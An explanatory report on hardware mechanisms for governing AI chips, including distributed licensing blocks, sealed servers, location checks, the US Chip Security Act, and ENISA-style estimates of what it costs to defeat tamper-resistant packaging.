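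Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that some Cold War seals have reportedly been broken, but they think it would be hard to do the same to a large share of a data centre's accelerators without anyone noticing. Their roadmap gives stronger protection lower priority because they expect companies to develop it commercially to keep model weights safe. The funded plan would therefore rely on others to build the protection needed against an owner who openly breaks an agreement.

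One prototype measures an accelerator's power consumption in fine detail. An owner can't easily falsify these measurements without physically modifying something, but the measurements give only a rough idea of what the accelerator is computing. The automatic checks in the full design still need significant research.

### Thousands of locks on one die

A single security module can be a single point of failure. An attacker who finds the wire that carries its permission to the rest of the chip has to change only that wire. Petrie's off-switch is meant to remove this weakness by dividing the permission among thousands of independent blocks, each of which works as follows:

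1. When the chip is switched on, the block's usage allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a random number and sends it out to whoever authorises the chip.
3. The authoriser signs that number with a private key and returns it as a licence.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its wiring, then raises its allowance.
5. Each operation lowers the allowance, and at zero the block stops working.

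Each block also does a small job that the chip needs, such as steering data left or right, so the chip's results are wrong if the block stops. The chip needs new licences to keep running, so an owner gains nothing by disconnecting it from the internet.

The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. Suppose a million chips with 10,000 blocks each receive two licences a day for five years. That makes 3.65 × 10¹³ licences. With 128-bit numbers, the chance that a new one matches any of them is

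3.65 × 10¹³ ÷ 2¹²⁸ ≈ 10⁻²⁵.

Petrie estimates that each block needs about 40,000 transistors, most of them for checking signatures. On an H100, with its 80 billion transistors, 10,000 blocks would take up

10,000 × 40,000 ÷ (80 × 10⁹) = 0.5 per cent

of the total.

An attacker with an ion beam would have to make thousands of precise changes next to circuits that the chip needs. Even if each change had a 99.9 per cent chance of leaving the chip intact, the chance of making 10,000 without damage would be

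0.999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00005,

or about one in 20,000. This overstates the protection somewhat, because an attacker might accept a chip with some damaged parts. Petrie himself expects that an attacker would have to disable a majority of the blocks.

The design also relies less on packaging than the others do. The blocks contain only a public key, so an attacker with a laser microscope finds no secret to steal. Petrie lists an enclosure as one of several extra defences. But the off-switch only controls whether the chip runs, and doesn't stop anyone from reading the model weights in its memory.

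Several weaknesses remain. If all the blocks have the same design, one logical flaw could compromise all of them, so Petrie recommends mixing several independently developed designs. A workload might also use parts of the chip that no block controls. The authoriser's private key also becomes a very valuable target, since a thief could license any number of chips and a saboteur who destroyed every copy could disable them all. Petrie's proposed safeguards include keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches, and requiring several parties to sign together.

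To guard against a future break in the cryptography, Petrie adds a variant that uses none. The block and the authoriser share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence has to contain 50 of them, chosen by the random number. After 100 licences, an eavesdropper knows up to 5,000 bits, or half. For the next licence, they would know about 25 of the 50 bits and have to guess the rest:

2²⁵ ≈ 34 million guesses

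At one guess a second, that takes about a year. But this variant again stores a secret on the chip, so an attacker who can read the fuses doesn't need to guess.

Nobody has publicly reported building such a chip. Petrie warns that adding the blocks could complicate the chip's layout, and that a faulty block could stop legitimate work. Each renewal also sends out about 10 kilobytes of data, which operators of data centres with no outside connection may not want to allow.

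### Sealed servers and early products

Apple already seals the servers for Private Cloud Compute, the service that handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple says it takes high-resolution images of each server's components, then closes the server and activates a tamper switch. Its staff check the servers again when they arrive at the data centre, and an outside observer monitors the process. The keys in each server receive a certificate only after these steps.

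Apple's arrangement is evidence that sealing and inspection can work in a large commercial service. It is an easier case than the proposals above, because Apple owns the servers and wants the seals to hold. The seals have to protect users against thieves, dishonest staff and tampering during shipping, but not against Apple itself.

Petrie and Aarne think the protection in the level 4 modules from IBM and Private Machines might suit accelerators if somebody can adapt it to the accelerators' size and heat. They found it unclear how well the modules would resist an attack by a state.

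Other companies rely on keys in existing processors. In 2025 Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were working on signed records of how a developer had trained a model. In EQTY Lab's approach, keys in the processor and the GPU sign a record of the software loaded at the start, and another key signs the code and data loaded later. An auditor can check the developer's logs against the signatures. This needs no new hardware, but anyone who extracts a processor's attestation key, as in the TEE.fail attack, can forge such records.

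### Locating chips with software

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is already used much more widely than any of the research proposals. Nvidia introduced it in December 2025 to let customers monitor their chips. On 30 November 2026 the company announced that cloud providers outside the United States that rent out its chips must use it, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings*. The software checks where each chip is and whether it is genuine, so that export officials can audit it. Nvidia says it covers more than 100,000 chips.

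One way for software to check a location is to time a reply. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Because no signal travels faster than light, the distance between them can be at most

distance = speed of light × time ÷ 2.

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within

300,000 kilometres per second × 0.01 seconds ÷ 2 = 1,500 kilometres.

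An owner can delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer.

The timing only proves the location of whatever signed the reply. If an attacker has extracted the chip's key, an ordinary computer near the server can answer while the chip is on another continent. Location checks therefore depend on physical protection, even though they run as software. Breaking that protection may be worthwhile for a smuggler because one successful method could hide many chips. Disconnecting a chip is easier, but then the owner has to explain why it stopped replying.

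Nvidia's requirement also doesn't appear to cover companies that buy chips for their own use. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes it as applying to certain cloud providers abroad. The software can report that a chip is missing, but nothing in the announcement suggests it can disable the chip.

### The Chip Security Act

US law may soon require similar checks. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to detect exported AI chips that have been diverted to countries such as China. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

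On 3 December 2026 the chair of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, Eastland reported a day later in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. This was the last approval needed from the lawmakers involved. Congress still had to pass the bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

The final wording was not yet public, but Eastland's sources described the changes as minimal. The latest published version is Huizenga's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which offered the Act as an addition to the House defence bill in June. It would let the Commerce Department choose among inspections, signed declarations from trusted companies, timed location checks and other methods. It does not direct the department to require a kill switch, or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. Chip makers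 could therefore comply at first without new packaging.

Stronger protection would come later, if at all. The department would have to study ways to prevent tampering, including their effect on performance, any new weaknesses they might introduce, and what it would cost to defeat them on a large scale. It could then make some of them compulsory. If the Act became law in mid-December 2026, the latest dates under the June text would be:

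| Step | Deadline | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Report on suitable methods | 210 days | July 2027 |
| First requirements for exported chips | One year | December 2027 |
| First study of stronger protection | Two years | December 2028 |
| Stronger requirements, if any | Two years after that study | December 2030 |

The original *Chip Security Act* (2025), from Rep. Huizenga's office, included a duty to tell the government about credible signs of tampering. Under the June text, the department may include a reporting rule but doesn't have to.

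*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises the committee's version for allowing "periodic" inspections, which need not be random. Rehman says she has no legal training, but her objection is sound because an owner who knows the inspection date can move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrive. The owner could also hide opened chips, so tamper-evident packaging would lose much of its value.

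The Act would also only help to find chips, not disable them. Bill Foster, one of its sponsors in the House, plans a stricter bill next year that would make advanced chips check for a valid licence before going online, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Reuters reported in 2025 that he had a similar plan. Such a law would give owners a direct reason to break into their chips, and enforcing it would require something like the CNAS module or Petrie's off-switch.

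### Backdoors, government abuse, cost and lost sales

Critics fear that such mechanisms could become backdoors. Nvidia argued in August 2025 that chips should have no kill switches or backdoors, since hackers and hostile governments could exploit them. CNAS says its mechanisms wouldn't need to monitor anyone secretly. Owners would know about the licence, and they could prove facts about their work without disclosing it.

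That addresses fears of spying well, but fears of outside control only partly. An operating licence is meant to let someone other than the owner stop the chip, and openness doesn't change that. Petrie therefore treats misuse of his security blocks to interrupt legitimate work as an attack the design must prevent.

Governments could also misuse the power legally, for instance by withholding licences in a trade dispute. Petrie and Aarne would require several parties to approve each new rule. If four out of five countries had to sign, no single country could impose a rule on the others. But if licences also needed four signatures, any two countries could stop everyone's chips by refusing to sign.

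To limit this danger, Petrie and Aarne consider a basic set of rules that nobody could revoke, under which chips would keep running at reduced speed. If someone later found a security flaw in those rules, fixing it would require the chip owners' cooperation.

The industry has mainly argued that tracking may not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) reports Foster's account that Nvidia's representatives told him, "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing. Nvidia didn't confirm it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Act, says prototype location checks already run on H100 chips.

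Nvidia's decision to require some customers to use Fleet Intelligence has since weakened the claim that tracking is infeasible. But all of this evidence concerns software, so it doesn't show that anyone can seal an accelerator at scale.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the government would spend $12 million up to 2031, mostly on ten extra staff. It puts the cost of the new duties on private companies below $214 million a year, but that figure leaves out the security mechanisms because the budget rules don't count the conditions of an export licence as a new duty. The estimate therefore doesn't show how much chip makers would have to pay, and it would be even less useful for judging the cost of a later requirement to add tamper protection to the package.

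In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He fears that AI chip buyers will turn to Chinese suppliers in the same way, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

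Those shipments were within China, where US controls already restricted sales, so they are weak evidence of how a customer in, say, India or Brazil would react to tracking. CNAS expects the opposite effect, because if chips could enforce rules on their own use, the government could relax some of its broad export bans and American companies could sell to more customers. Under the June text of the Act, the Commerce Department may recommend looser export rules for chips with the required mechanisms. It could also waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness.

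Buyers would probably object more to a sealed module that can destroy the chip than to a location check. A false alarm could set off the module, and buyers would also have to trust a foreign government or supplier not to set it off on purpose.

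## How much does protective packaging raise the cost of an attack?

The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to study what it would cost to defeat stronger chip protection on a large scale. No public estimate of this cost seems to exist for an AI accelerator. Laboratories that certify smartcards and bank security modules rate the difficulty of attacks, but in points rather than money.

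### How evaluators score an attack

These laboratories work under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. In Europe they follow guidance from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a draft of version 2 of this guidance, sets out the points. ENISA's web page, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024), now lists the final text, dated 16 December 2025, as applicable.

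Evaluators score each attack twice, once for developing and demonstrating it and once for repeating it on another device, assuming the attacker then has full instructions. The table applies this scheme to *Leakback CRC*, in which Seifert and colleagues read the configuration of an AMD 7-Series chip through its backside. The score is only rough because the times, the number of samples, the reliance on public information and the price of the microscope are assumptions.

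| Factor | What earns points | Developing | Repeating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | From an hour to more than four months | 5 (over a month) | 4 (under a week) |
| Expertise | From none to experts in several fields | 5 (expert) | 4 (expert) |
| Knowledge of the product | From public documents to designs that only a few insiders may see | 0 (public) | 0 (public) |
| Access | Needing ten or more samples; a package that is hard to remove | 0 | 0 |
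| Equipment | Price, with steps at €10,000 and €200,000 | 5 (over €200,000) | 6 (over €200,000) |
| Open samples | Needing special test versions, for example with protections switched off | 0 | Does not apply |
| Total | | 15 | 14 |

The sum is 29, which ENISA calls "moderate" (25 to 30 points), one level below the top rating of "high" (31 or more). The total would rise to 31 if repeating the attack took up to a month, and fall to 25 if the evaluators gave the microscope a lower rating because laboratories rent such equipment out.

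The package adds nothing to this score. ENISA puts standard packages in the lowest category of effort when the attacker can attack from the more accessible side, typically the back for a flip chip. Stacked packages filled with resin add 3 points. A package with an active mesh that the chip monitors adds 6, as do two joined chips that only work together. Six more points would raise the *Leakback CRC* score to 35, well into the top level.

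ENISA illustrates the points for packaging with a hypothetical laser attack on one vulnerable chip. The attack scores 18 when the chip is in a simple package, 21 when it is in a stacked package, and 24 when it is glued to another chip that it depends on. Even the package that is hardest to attack raises the chip's resistance by only one level, from "basic" to "enhanced-basic".

These points are a crude measure for accelerators. They don't depend on how small a hole the mesh can detect, and ENISA describes them as guidelines in an area that is less mature than the scoring of other attacks. Destroying up to nine samples also adds no points, which is reasonable for smartcards but not for chips that cost tens of thousands of dollars each.

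Larger sealed devices, such as bank security modules, have separate rules. Under ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), evaluators distinguish attacks on the enclosure, on the circuit board and on the inside of a chip. They measure time in working hours and count each hour a machine runs unattended as a third of an hour. Breaking the seal isn't a complete attack unless the attacker also reaches something worth protecting.

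Under both sets of rules, evaluators score the whole attack route once and use the highest level of expertise that any step requires. If an enclosure and a chip shield both require the same kind of expert, the second barrier adds points mainly for the extra time. That seems fair, since an attacker needs to hire the expert only once.

### The one-time cost and the cost per chip

The total score hides a difference that matters a great deal for a fleet of accelerators. Suppose an attacker spends F once to develop an attack, and then m on each chip. For N chips, the cost of each is

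cost per chip = F ÷ N + m

The table shows this for a development cost of $10 million. All the figures are illustrative.

| Chips attacked | Cost per chip if m = $500 | Cost per chip if m = $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000,500 | $10,050,000 |
| 100 | $100,500 | $150,000 |
| 10,000 | $1,500 | $51,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $510 | $50,010 |

For a thief who needs the weights from one chip, nearly all the cost is in developing the attack, and packaging helps mainly by making that development harder. Whether it is worthwhile for an owner to unlock 10,000 chips depends on the cost per chip.

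If a rack costs $4 million, as MIRI estimates, and holds 72 accelerators, each accelerator costs about $56,000, including its share of the other equipment. Unlocking a chip for $1,500 would add less than 3 per cent to that price, while unlocking it for $51,000 would nearly double it. An owner who could buy an unrestricted accelerator for less than the combined sum would have no reason to attack the restricted one. A country under an export ban may not have that choice, so it might pay far more than a buyer with access to the open market would.

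Petrie and Aarne list what determines whether an attack on hardware can spread across a fleet: how often the modification succeeds, how much equipment is available, and how much time and money each chip takes. The success rate can easily matter most. If each attempt costs c, succeeds with probability s and otherwise ruins a chip worth P, the average cost of one success is

m = (c + (1 − s) × P) ÷ s

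With c at $500 and P at $56,000, m is about $6,800 at a success rate of 90 per cent and $57,000 at 50 per cent. A module that destroys its accelerator in half of all attempts would make each successful attack cost more than a new accelerator, even if each attempt took only an afternoon. Attackers could lower m by practising on more chips first, but the chips they ruined would raise F.

Equipment limits the pace too. If one workstation can alter a chip a week, altering 10,000 chips in a year takes about 200 workstations. ENISA normally gives its top ratings to equipment that costs more than €200,000. At that price, the workstations would cost €40 million, or €4,000 a chip. The attackers would also need people to run them, and ENISA notes that only a small number of experienced experts operate such machines.

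### When one stolen secret works everywhere

If developing an attack exposes a master key that all devices share, ENISA tells evaluators to give no points for repeating the attack, because the instructions will already contain the key. In the formula, m falls to almost zero. A $10 million attack then costs $1,000 per chip for 10,000 chips and $10 per chip for a million, however well the packaging protects the other chips.

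If every chip has a different key, an attacker has to break into each chip separately. Unique keys also make it possible to block a stolen key. ENISA compares a card whose own keys stop working within days of its reported loss with a card that holds keys for a whole system. An attacker who needs a week would be too late to use the first card's keys, but the system's keys may still be worth a year's work.

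Blocking works for bank cards because customers report them missing, but an owner who opens their own accelerator won't report it. An attacker can also use one extracted attestation key to vouch for any number of computers, as TEE.fail showed, so whoever checks attestations should watch for the same key in use in several places at once.

Petrie and Aarne describe a cluster in which each accelerator encrypts its outgoing data with a single key and gives that key to every accelerator that should receive the data. This is efficient because AI workloads often send the same data to many chips. But someone who breaks into one receiver can read the traffic of every accelerator that sends to it, and can forge messages from them. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each sender occasionally sign a summary of its past messages with a private key that never leaves the sender. This would expose forgeries but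 wouldn't prevent eavesdropping.

Unique keys also help little if they all protect the same thing. As with the encrypted firmware discussed earlier, one leaked copy would work on every accelerator of that model.

### How inspection changes the calculation

An owner who wants to cheat secretly has to consider the risk of getting caught as well as the cost of the attack. If a fraction f of the chips have been opened and an inspector recognises an opened chip with probability d, the chance that n inspections find at least one is

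1 − (1 − f × d)ⁿ

This assumes that the fleet is much larger than the sample.

| Chips opened | Intrusions that the seals reveal | Chance that 300 inspections find one | Inspections needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | All | 95% | About 300 |
| 1% | Half | 78% | About 600 |
| 0.1% | All | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 0.1% | Half | 14% | About 6,000 |

Seals that miss half of all intrusions can therefore still be useful, because doubling the number of inspections makes up for the misses, provided each opened chip has its own independent chance of showing a trace. Suppose instead there is an even chance that the owner has found a method that never leaves a trace, and that the seals otherwise reveal every intrusion. Then 300 inspections have only about a 48 per cent chance of finding a trace, and no number of inspections can raise that above 50 per cent. Inspectors who keep finding nothing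 can't tell whether the owner is honest or has beaten the seals.

The formula also assumes that the inspectors choose chips at random from a complete list. Choosing whole racks means less walking and fewer interruptions, but is more likely to miss opened chips if the owner has grouped them together. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 accelerators in 139 racks, and the owner has put all 100 opened ones into two of them. Four randomly chosen racks contain 288 accelerators, nearly as many as in the first row of the table, but the chance that they include either of the two racks is about 6 per cent.

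The list of chips matters as much as how inspectors draw a sample from it, because an owner could report opened chips as lost or broken. Inspectors therefore need serial numbers from the maker and a limit on how many chips may go missing without an explanation.

Random inspection works badly against someone who needs only a few chips. If the owner has opened ten chips out of 100,000, inspectors would have to examine about 26,000 for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, even if the seals revealed every opening.

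Petrie and Aarne think imperfect protection is enough if it makes breaking the rules not worth it for most actors in most circumstances. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention, which they say made secret violations less worthwhile through impromptu inspections. The convention is a poor example because it has no routine inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it.

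### What could a state laboratory do?

From the public literature, Petrie and Aarne conclude that the best enclosures are very difficult to get through. They think states can probably still do it, and so can pay F, but they find it hard to estimate m, the cost of each additional device. A defender who fears the theft of weights has reason to worry that states can probably get in, while the unknown m is the bigger problem for a licensing scheme.

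Certification doesn't establish how long a module would delay a state. ENISA expects the testing of a new smartcard chip to take about three person-months, while a state could assign far more people to an attack for years. Evaluators can extrapolate from their measurements, but the scale for scoring attack time has no steps between four months and the point at which an attack takes too long to be useful. When nothing more specific is known, ENISA suggests putting that point at three to five years. A module that would delay a state laboratory for six months could therefore get the same points for time as one that would delay it for two years.

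Petrie and Aarne mention rumours of secret US projects with stronger protection, and suggest that officials with access to classified work might be better able to judge what is feasible. A funded independent team could measure m directly by attacking 50 sealed accelerators and recording how the time and the number of ruined chips fell with practice.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, divides attackers into commercial actors, well-resourced non-state groups and nation states. Ansari argues that the right standard is tamper-evident assurance comparable to International Atomic Energy Agency inspections, not unbreakable hardware. This standard makes sense for a state that wants to appear compliant, but it requires inspectors to have regular access.

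Ansari also rates 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware by how close they are to use. The ones a treaty would need most, such as counting computations on the chip and enforcing limits in hardware, are among the least mature, so any estimate of the cost of attacking them would be a guess about products that don't exist yet.

### Ways around the package

All these estimates assume that the attacker goes through the packaging. Under assumptions similar to those for *Leakback CRC*, the DDRop memory-bus tap scores about 18 points, 11 for developing the attack and 7 for repeating it. A shield over the processor wouldn't change that score. If the data an attacker wants also passes through ordinary memory modules, the attacker can use the tap instead, so the tap's score is the one that measures how hard the data is to get.

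Exploiting a software flaw can be even cheaper, because once someone has found the flaw, using it on another chip costs almost nothing. Petrie and Aarne expect that a company evading domestic rules might look for firmware flaws or buy information about them, partly because it could plausibly deny having done so on purpose. Ansari considers limits based on the performance counters in today's accelerators the weakest option against a determined owner. Engineers designed those counters for debugging, and firmware can reach them, so an enclosure that keeps out probe needles would not protect them from software commands.

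An owner may not have to alter any chip to break a rule. Petrie and Aarne note that if a rule limits cluster size, the owner could secretly add bridging devices to join clusters that are supposed to be separate. If a rule relies on software to identify the workloads it covers, the owner could disguise a forbidden workload so that the software misclassifies it.

An attacker could also avoid the package through the supply-chain routes described earlier, by diverting accelerators before anyone fits the protection or by planting a backdoor during design or manufacturing. A backdoor would be in every chip of that model, so using it would again cost almost nothing per chip.

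Insiders can also make a physical attack easier. If an attack depends on design details that only a few people at the maker are allowed to see, ENISA adds up to 9 points for the difficulty of getting them, compared with 6 points for the hardest package. An employee who hands over the details could therefore save an outside attacker more effort than an active mesh adds.

Stealing the key that signs firmware updates or operating licences might do the most damage. An attacker with that key could make every chip accept a version without the rule, and the packaging would protect that version as well as it protected the original. Requiring several parties to sign makes the theft harder, but it may be difficult to prove afterwards that nobody misused the keys. A signature easily proves that someone approved an update, as Petrie and Aarne point out, but proving that nobody approved a secret one would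 probably take evidence from every device that holds the signing key.
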